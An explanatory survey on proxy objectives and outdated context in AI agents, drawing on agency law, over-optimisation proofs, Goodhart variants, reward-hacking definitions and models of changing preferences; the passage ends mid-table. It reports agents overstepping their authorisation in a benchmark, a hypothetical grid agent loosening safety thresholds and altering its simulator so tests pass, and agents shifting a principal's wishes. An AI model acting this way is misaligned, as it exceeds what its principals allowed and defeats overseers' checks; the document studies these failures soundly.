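# Proxy objectives and outdated context in autonomous agents acting for principals

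## Acting for someone with a partial goal and old facts

Software that acts on someone's behalf usually pursues a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. It also relies on a record of the person's circumstances, which may contain outdated context, meaning information that was once accurate and no longer is. Both can lead the software to do something the person would refuse. Researchers study this problem as part of AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scholars in economics and law have long studied similar problems that arise when one party acts for another.

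Much of the vocabulary comes from those older fields. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions for a principal, and is now usually a language model with access to tools. The true objective is everything the principal cares about in the outcome, whether or not anyone stated it. The proxy objective, or proxy, is the part of the true objective, or the substitute for it, that the agent actually pursues. Outdated context includes old wishes and instructions as well as old facts. Missing context is a relevant fact or instruction that the agent lacks, either because nobody supplied it or because the system has lost it. The difference between outdated and missing context matters because an agent that might have asked about a missing fact can rely on an outdated one without asking.

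*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a language-model agent as a language model combined with software that provides planning, memory and tool use. The principal types an instruction, which is often added to standing instructions from the developer. The model breaks the task into steps and writes out the next one, for example a query to an airline's booking system. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished. At each step, the model can use only its general knowledge from training and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Anything the agent has to retain for longer goes into stored memory, typically a database from which the software fetches notes that seem relevant to the task. A fact about the principal can therefore fail to affect a decision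 because nobody stored it, because the database holds an earlier version, or because the software did not fetch it at the time of the decision.

### Four combinations of goal and facts

Suppose a traveller sets up such an agent in January. She tells it to keep fares low and notes in her profile that her dates are flexible by a week. The agent books her on a Thursday flight in March to the city where her parents live. Then her father falls ill and his surgeon schedules an operation for that Friday, so she needs to fly by Thursday. The agent finds a seat on the following Monday's flight for $180 less and has to decide whether to switch.

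Let S be the money saved by rebooking and D the dollar value the traveller places on avoiding a later arrival. An agent with her full goal rebooks when S is greater than D. With invented figures, D for a four-day delay might be $30 if her dates are flexible, but $2,000 if the delay would make her miss her father's operation on Friday. An agent with the partial goal considers only S.

| | Old facts: dates flexible | Current facts: she must arrive by Friday |
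|---|---|---|
| **Partial goal: fare only** | Scores the change at +$180 and rebooks | Scores the change at +$180 and rebooks |
| **Full goal: fare and arrival date** | Scores the change at $180 − $30 = +$150 and rebooks | Scores the change at $180 − $2,000 = −$1,820 and keeps the Thursday flight |

The agent with the partial goal and current facts rebooks the ticket even though the news of the operation is in its context window, because its score doesn't depend on the arrival date. The agent with the full goal and old facts also rebooks. It takes the arrival date into account using the right formula, but its value of D is for a traveller whose dates are flexible. The agent with both faults rebooks too, and only the agent with the full goal and current facts leaves the ticket alone.

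In January all four agents would have been right to take a $180 saving. The fare was a good enough proxy while the dates were flexible, and the illness made the omission harmful. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern: when a designer leaves something out of the objective, the system will often push it to an extreme value to get the best score. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later gave this pattern a formal model. Goodhart's law is a more general statement of it and goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Kolt gives the law in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A low fare is a fair sign of a good booking as long as nobody chooses bookings by fare alone, but an agent that does will also pick flights that are cheap because they leave on the wrong day.

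The two faults need different remedies because they enter the calculation at different places. To fix the partial goal, somebody has to change what the agent scores, by adding the arrival date, having the agent learn what else the traveller cares about, or limiting how far it may go to get a lower fare. Updating her profile doesn't help if the agent ignores the date. To fix the old facts, somebody has to change what the agent reads. It could check her calendar again before it acts, or treat a note from January as doubtful by March. Without current facts, an agent with a richer objective would still compute the wrong D. Asking the traveller "Shall I move you to Monday?" deals with both faults, because she can answer with her full goal and current facts in mind, but it takes some of the time she delegated the job to save.

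Three of the four agents make the same rebooking, so the action alone does not reveal its cause. An engineer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. The outdated profile caused the rebooking if the agent keeps the Thursday flight once it has the news of the operation, and the incomplete goal caused it if the agent keeps that flight once the arrival date counts in its score. When both faults are present, neither change alone alters the outcome, so an engineer who updated the profile and saw the same rebooking would be wrong to conclude that the old profile had been harmless. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that an agent has neither fault, because all four agents would have left the booking alone if the Monday flight had cost more than the Thursday one.

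### Actions that the principal would reject

An action counts as one the principal would reject if she would refuse it when asked immediately before it took effect, knowing the relevant facts. Every rebooking in the table meets this definition. The agent did not necessarily do wrong each time, though, and the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on acting for others, helps explain why.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contain the leading American summary of agency law. Agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, that authority covers acts that the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and acts "necessary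 or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act". In Open Casebook's example, a driver delivering a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account but may not sell the principal's house.

Under section 2.02, the travel agent's authority depends on the traveller's objectives as well as her words, so "keep fares low" is not the whole of the assignment. If the agent knows what she means by the phrase, that meaning governs. If not, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it, given the circumstances of which the agent has notice. Few reasonable people who knew about the operation would read it as permission to arrive on Monday. The relevant understanding is the one the agent has when it decides, so an interpretation that was reasonable in January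 may be unreasonable in March. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes this as a duty to interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, also contrasts the agent with fiduciaries who act as substitutes for the people they serve and decide what is in their best interests. On that view, the travel agent should ask what the traveller would want it to do now, rather than whether the journey is good for her.

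Authority can also end without any communication from the principal. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to its acting for her. Open Textbooks gives the example of an agent instructed to buy silver, who may have to infer that the order no longer stands if the price doubles overnight. The father's operation is a similar change, at least for this flight. Revocation under section 3.10, by contrast, requires the principal to communicate her decision and takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

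These rules separate cases in the table that look alike from the outside. The agent that has the news but scores only the fare acts outside its authority. Whether an agent with old facts does so too depends on what it had reason to know. If the traveller told only her family, the agent's reading of its instructions was reasonable, and under the rule that Open Textbooks quotes, a human agent in that position would not owe her damages merely because she later repudiated the change. If the hospital's message was in a mailbox the agent had permission to read, its action is much harder to excuse. A principal would therefore reject some authorised actions as well as the unauthorised ones. All the actions a principal would reject matter when judging whether a system serves its user, but only the unauthorised ones matter when judging whether it acted properly on the information it had.

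The end of the agent's actual authority does not cancel the ticket, either. Under section 3.11, the agent may keep apparent authority for as long as an outsider can reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent still acts for her. An airline that receives a change request from her usual account has no reason to doubt it. The traveller may well be held to the Monday flight even though her agent had no right to book it. This is a reason to look for the mistake before the action takes effect.

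An agent can exceed its legal authority without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents stay within their authorisation. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. She loses nothing important, but the agent has exceeded its assignment. Each of the benchmark's 286 tasks pairs an instruction with criteria for completing it and a separate list of unauthorised actions, so an agent can complete the task and still fail. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so about as often when the action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). Zhang and colleagues derived the tasks from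 44 documented cases in which real agents had overstepped, and they deliberately left the forbidden route open, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But the results show that measuring only completed tasks or damage done would miss many of these actions.

### How far agency law carries over to AI agents

The traveller's software is probably not an agent in law. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the commentary covers only the position "at present" and that several legal scholars dispute it. Applying agency law directly might also backfire. Kolt cites Simon Chesterman's point that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine would help least when an AI system is no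 longer under its user's control. Kolt avoids the dispute by using agency law as an "analytic lens", a source of concepts and standards, and leaves open whether courts should apply it to software. Sections 2.02 and 3.09 can be used in the same way, to describe what a good agent would do.

The account of discretion carries over best. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify the platform, customers or methods, and no instruction could cover everything. A human agent fills such gaps by inferring what the principal would want and, in some circumstances, has a duty to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to remain uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with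 this: agents that consulted the principal before completing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for those that did not. This is a correlation, and the agents that asked may have differed in other ways or faced different tasks.

The remedies carry over less well. Much of agency law and economics assumes an agent with interests of its own, and uses commissions, profit shares or the threat of liability to align them with the principal's. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, so these incentives have little effect. This fits the agent with old facts, which gains nothing from the rebooking and would do better with better information. It fits the fare-only agent less well, because that agent is neither disloyal, like a broker who takes a secret commission, nor incompetent. Making it more capable would mainly help it find lower fares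 and would do little to stop it choosing the wrong days.

Legal tests that depend on what the agent "knows" are also hard to apply to AI agents. Kolt writes that how to establish what an AI agent knows is an open scientific question, and that it is unclear how to decide what it should know. For a language-model agent, a fact may be in the context window, in stored memory that the software did not search, or in an inbox that the agent could have opened. The legal concept of notice does not determine which of these should count, so an engineer who wants to test an agent against section 3.09 has to choose.

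### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about partial goals and old facts comes from proofs and formal models, controlled experiments, and reports of deployed agents. A proof shows that a failure follows from stated assumptions, and its relevance depends on how closely a real agent meets them. In experiments, researchers supply the incomplete goal or the old fact themselves and can vary one while holding the other constant, but the tasks are usually simpler than a person's actual affairs. Reports of deployed agents describe real losses to real principals, but they seldom include a full record of the agent's goal and the contents of its context window when it acted. Without that record, it is hard to tell which of the three rebooking agents a case resembles.

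## Proofs about a fixed proxy in a changing situation

When the traveller's father fell ill, a low fare stopped being a reliable sign of a good booking. An agent's own actions can also make a proxy fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose proxy is useful at first but becomes harmful as the agent pursues it, even though the principal's values don't change.

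In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute in the state s = (s₁, …, s_L) rises. Resources are limited by a constraint g(s) ≤ 0, where g also rises with every attribute, so the attributes cannot all keep increasing. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ. The principal can change the world only through the agent, and she gives it a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The agent then moves the world through feasible states and in the long run raises the proxy as high as the resources allow. It can use any method to do this.

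### Four attributes and a proxy for two of them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and true utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers choose the proxy A + B.

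Suppose the feed starts with A and B at 3 and C and D at 6. These figures are invented, but they fit the high initial diversity and well-being that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine. The squares add up to 90, so the agent can first use the spare resources to raise A and B to 3.74 each. After that, any further gain in A and B must come from C and D. The table shows the results when the agent takes equally from both.

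| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4, 6.4, 3, 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility peaks at 20, the highest total the constraint allows, and then drops well below its starting value. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where improving it further lowers the true objective. Designers who watched only the proxy would miss the drop, because the proxy improves in every row.

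### Why the loss is unavoidable in the model

By Theorem 1, if the agent's path converges to some state s*, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends at its floor (s*ₖ = bₖ). If one of them ended above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so s* would not be the end of the path.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the result is bad as well. Call optimisation u-costly if it is sure to bring true utility down to u or lower in the long run. The theorem concerns the states that are both feasible and worth at least u:

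{s : g(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number β such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < β. This means that if the sets are compact and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the principal put in the proxy.

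Compact here means closed and bounded, so the states worth at least u do not extend infinitely in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say loosely that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The limit on squares has this effect because each further unit of A uses up more of the allowed total than the last. Compactness would fail with a limit on the plain sum, such as A + B + C + D ≤ 20, because an agent could keep lowering C by one unit and raising A by one unit without changing the total.

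The proof uses the same small trade as Theorem 1. Because the set of states with true utility of at least u is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower an attribute the proxy omits a little and raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its true utility is below u. An agent that keeps approaching the highest possible proxy score must therefore leave the set. In the example, the best proxy score among states with true utility of at least 19 is about 12.6, while the best score overall is 14.1. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take a set that is not compact and construct a proxy and a path on which the agent maximises the proxy while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

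The lower bounds on the attributes limit how much the theorem implies for a particular principal. No attribute in the example can go below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if something the principal values can keep getting worse without limit.

### How a good proxy goes out of date

To find when pursuing the proxy becomes harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂g/∂sᵢ), the true utility gained per unit of resources used on it. In the example, an extra unit of any attribute adds 1 to true utility and uses 2sᵢ of the budget, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ).

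At the start, the sensitivities are 0.167 for A and B and 0.083 for C and D. Resources therefore do twice as much good in revenue and engagement (A and B) as in diversity and well-being (C and D), and designers who can name only two attributes are right to name A and B. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and trading one attribute for another brings no further gain. By (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), the order has reversed. The sensitivities are 0.078 for A and B and 0.167 for C and D, so the right proxy would be C + D.

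Diminishing returns usually produce this reversal. Proposition 1 shows that the compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the resources needed for a further unit stay above some positive minimum.

The designers' values never change. If interviewed again at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), they would give the same formula as at the start. Their choice of A and B is out of date because it depended on the levels of all four attributes, which the agent has since changed. Updating a stored profile of the principal's wishes would therefore not help this agent, but measuring C and D would reveal the problem. Other models allow the principal's wishes to change.

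### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which a measure M can come apart from a goal G. The recommender is a case of what they call extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for M moves the world into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. This can happen because somebody fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, and terms that were too small to notice there become large at the extremes. It can also happen through a change in regime, for which they give this model:

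G = M + x where M ≤ a
G = M + y where M > a

A person who has seen only values of M up to a can learn the relationship in that range perfectly and still be wrong above it. With x = 0, y = −5 and a = 10, a score of 10 is worth 10 but a score of 11 is worth only 6. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the same reading goes with more damage than before. Another is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. In the recommender, the boundary lies at a proxy score of 10. Beyond it, further gains in the proxy lower true utility, which is worse than a one-off drop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as especially worrying because the change in behaviour is sharp and often comes with little or no warning.

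Regressional Goodhart can occur without a change of region. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, picking the highest M also tends to pick favourable noise, so the true value tends to fall short of the score. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which will pass over some better players who are shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, though in their simple model a higher score still predicts a higher true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, or roughly how often the measure is wildly wrong, and that long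 tails favour the strong form.

In causal Goodhart, the person using a measure breaks its link with the goal by acting on the measure. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without improving learning. If builders use a wind-speed model to site many windmills in one area, the windmills may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model, even if the builders understood the original relationship correctly. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The cobra effect is named after a possibly legendary story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

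Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy as the state changes. This is a response to extremal failures, but it would not by itself stop another party from exploiting the updated proxy.

### Restraining the agent and updating the proxy

The paper's simplest remedy leaves the proxy unchanged but requires the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The principal sets the proxy equal to her true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at those values. By Proposition 2, the proxy and true utility then agree on every state the agent may enter, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. In the example, A and B rise to 3.74 and the total stops at 19.5, slightly below the best total. The price-cutting travel agent would be restrained this way if it could change the fare but not the arrival date.

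Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the unmentioned attributes are presumably many and unknown, which makes it hard to hold them all constant. A principal who could list them would already have stated much of her full goal. Holding them constant also assumes that only the agent changes the world. If the surgeon brought the operation forward to Wednesday, it would be wrong to instruct the agent to keep the arrival on Thursday.

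The principal could instead look at the path so far at regular intervals of length δ, and each time keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Proposition 3 shows that this does not help against the worst possible agent, which could raise an attribute in the proxy at a tiny rate ε while cutting an unmentioned one at the rate 1/ε. However short δ is, some ε is small enough for the principal to have lost by the time she looks. Her best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, which she gets by switching the agent off immediately.

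To do better, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient agent, one that never moves any attribute further than its gain in the proxy requires. Such an agent reduces diversity only as far as it must to raise revenue. Under Theorem 3, the proxy should include the J attributes whose sensitivities are strictly the largest, with the others entered at their current values. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it shifts resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. This gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from changing sensitivities grows with the square of that distance, so the gain is larger over a short enough distance.

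Proposition 4 makes "short enough" precise by limiting the product of the agent's speed and the time between updates. If the agent's speed stays below ε and updates are δ apart, it travels less than εδ between them. The principal is sure to gain as long as every state within distance εδ lies in the neighbourhood from Theorem 3. An agent that works twice as fast therefore needs updates twice as often.

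Suppose the recommender raises A and B by half a unit each per day. Designers who look after four days find (5, 5, 5, 5), a total of 20, and can stop there. Designers who look after eight days find (7, 7, 1, 1), a total of 16, which is less than they started with. They would find the same after four days if the agent worked twice as fast. The proxy rises by the same amount every day, so designers can't tell from it how fast C and D are changing. On the eighth day alone, C and D each fall from about 2.8 to 1. The speed in Proposition 4 counts movement in all the attributes, so a cap on how fast the proxy may rise would not satisfy the proposition's condition.

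Updating can also stall before it reaches the best state, because the guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), A, B and C tie, so a principal limited to two attributes is stuck at a total of 19.2. Proposition 5 avoids this by combining both remedies. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. From (4, 4, 4, 7.2), the procedure first sets A and D to about 5.8, then A and B to 5, then C and D to 5, raising the total to 20. If utility is concave and the constraint convex, roughly meaning that returns never increase, the procedure converges to the best feasible state from any start.

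### What the principal has to know

These guarantees depend heavily on the model's assumption that the principal observes every attribute, including those the proxy leaves out. The recommender's designers left out well-being because it was so hard to measure, yet the update requires them to notice that it has fallen. The remedy suits a principal who can see everything but can convey only a little of it to the agent, and does much less for one who omitted an attribute because she could not observe it.

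The principal must also know the sensitivities, or at least how they rank. At (5.5, 5.5, 4.4, 4.4), they are about 0.09 for A and B and 0.11 for C and D, so the proxy should change. A principal who believes that C and D are still at 6 will calculate 0.08 for them and choose the old proxy again. The update can therefore fail even when the outdated context is the principal's own.

Efficiency is a strong assumption for today's software. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake destroys something of value and gains nothing on its proxy. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which suggests that such waste will be common. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not hinder the principal's efforts to change the proxy.

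The model's agent also moves continuously, whereas a change of flight takes the traveller from Thursday to Monday in one action, with no intermediate state in which she could notice and intervene. When single actions are this large, any update must come before the action to be soon enough.

### Proxies that are safe to leave alone

A principal who cannot keep watch might look for a proxy that never needs correcting. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that such proxies are very rare. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted. They call a true reward function and a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

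J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from one policy to the other raises the score on the proxy but lowers the true reward. In the wider sense, reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen's value rises to 3, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. A change in circumstances, such as guests coming to dinner, could therefore make the same proxy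 unsafe.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it has some volume, then a proxy that is unhackable on that set and does not rate all its policies equally must rank them exactly as the true reward does. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action times the discounted number of times the policy takes it. In the space of these visit counts, a reward function is a direction, and policies score higher the further they lie along it. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one reward and lowers the other, and a set with volume has room for that change. The theorem still applies when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered, because those also form a set with volume.

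A finite set of policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Theorem 2 states this result for every finite set, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding the condition on visit counts. With just two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or constant, respectively. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed proxy may do little more than treat as equal two policies that the principal would rank differently.

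*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with a wrong model of the world, a formal analogue of agents with outdated facts. The guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart in that setting, so limiting an agent to a short list of options gives less assurance against false beliefs than against a partial goal.

Skalse and colleagues consider their own definition arguably too strict. It would count a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable because the robot could, in principle, neglect the dishes and solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a milder definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy yields less true reward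 than the base policy does. If the recommender's starting feed is the baseline, the state worth 14.1 counts as hacking and the state worth 18.8 does not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired through feedback is not hackable in this milder sense, so here too the safety comes from updating the proxy.

### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

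Even if nearly every proxy is hackable, a principal can still try to stop optimising before the true reward falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) first measured how often such a fall occurs. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and optimised proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell with increasing optimisation pressure in 19.3% of the experiments, so over-optimisation was common in these environments but far from universal.

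The explanation uses the same geometry. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves a policy through it in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, the proxy and the true reward both rise if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along the surface. This new direction may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Each further face forces another turn that may have the same effect, and the proxy gains less per unit of distance as training continues.

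That shrinking gain is what their stopping rule uses. Suppose the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

with ‖R₁‖ the length of the proxy's direction within the solid. While the gain is steeper than this, every reward function within the angle θ is rising too. Once it is shallower, at least one of them would fall, and the principal cannot rule out that hers is the one. In all their experiments the rule prevented the drop.

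The rule also works for the recommender, although Karwowski and colleagues did not design it for that setting. The proxy points along (1, 1, 0, 0) and true utility along (1, 1, 1, 1), so the angle between them is 45°. With θ set to 45°, the rule stops the agent exactly at the peak, (5, 5, 5, 5). With a cautious 60°, the agent stops as soon as the spare resources run out, at a true utility of 19.5. With an overconfident 30°, it continues past the peak, and true utility falls to about 19.3. The designers must know the angle and measure how far the agent has moved in every dimension, but unlike Proposition 4, the rule does not require them to know which attributes matter most at each moment.

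In the experiments, the rule's caution lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating θ from the data behind a learned reward or from expert judgement. An estimate made in January could be too small by March if the principal's situation has changed, and the rule would not detect the error.

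### How much a fixed objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a designer who sets an objective once, before the agent has learned about its environment, and never returns to it. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns how its environment works and finds the policy that scores best. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information I(r*; r̂), in bits, that the proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r* if the result is to be safe:

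I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the lowest expected reward that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best objective anyone could choose without knowing the designer's wishes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two biased coins with these probabilities of heads are, and it grows large when random objectives lead to almost worthless outcomes. Each outcome has an average probability, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

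The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the objective before knowing which outcomes the environment will allow. Naming one safe outcome is therefore of little use. The objective has to contain a contingency plan, in effect a list of about 1/p safe outcomes, so that at least one is likely to be achievable. For a coding agent whose outcomes are complete histories of prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

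They illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. They argue that a designer could patch either loophole after discovering it, but that there are too many possible loopholes to exclude beforehand.

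The size of the bound in practice depends on values that Marklund and colleagues argue for but do not measure. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is small beside an ordinary training set. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large here too, but they treat all the outcomes in a group as equally attainable, which is doubtful for broad groups. For example, "the lights stay on and nobody overrides the safety system" may be attainable in almost any environment, even though no exact history of a power grid is likely to occur.

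In Marklund and colleagues' model, limiting the agent's capabilities avoids the problem, as it did for Karwowski and colleagues. Under what Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, even a proxy with very little information can be better than having no informed agent, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist but gives no method for finding them. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent that keeps updating its objective, by observing the designer's feedback or asking about outcomes it is unsure of, to do better than one with a fixed objective. They leave open under what conditions this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

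## Models of changing wishes and of when to ask

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal's values stay fixed, so her proxy only needs updating to reflect changes in the state of the world. Real principals also change their minds, sometimes because of the agent. An agent that works from last month's wishes may pursue something its principal no longer wants. But an agent scored on satisfying her latest wishes can also raise its score by changing what she wants.

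### Adding the principal's wishes to the model

Researchers usually describe an agent that acts over many steps with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that scores each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t:

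E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1

In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), the same reward function R scores every step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. Its dynamic-reward MDP adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule gives the probabilities of the next θ as well as the next state. Those probabilities depend on the agent's action, so the agent can influence which reward function the person will have later.

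Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The old instruction is outdated context if her present wishes take priority, but a safeguard against exactly this request if her earlier wishes do.

The traveller with the sick father poses no such dilemma, because her circumstances changed but her values did not. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they note that current methods for learning rewards from people's behaviour do not separate the two. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, so even full knowledge of the person's past, present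 and future wishes would not determine what the agent should do.

### Whose wishes count, and from when

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue for a person whose wishes change. The last column of the table applies them to Alice, using the invented assumption that she would still have drifted back to fast food without an assistant, but more slowly.

| Objective | Wishes that count | Best policy for Alice |
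|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | Refuse fast food throughout |
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at each step | Soothe her health worries early, then order fast food |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end, applied to every step | The same, however much the early steps upset her |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held at each step without the agent | Refuse at first, then order once she would have changed her mind anyway |
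| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at each step, provided the agent does not alter how they develop | Follow her current wish only where this leaves her later wishes unaffected |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, for the next step only | Order whatever she wants now |
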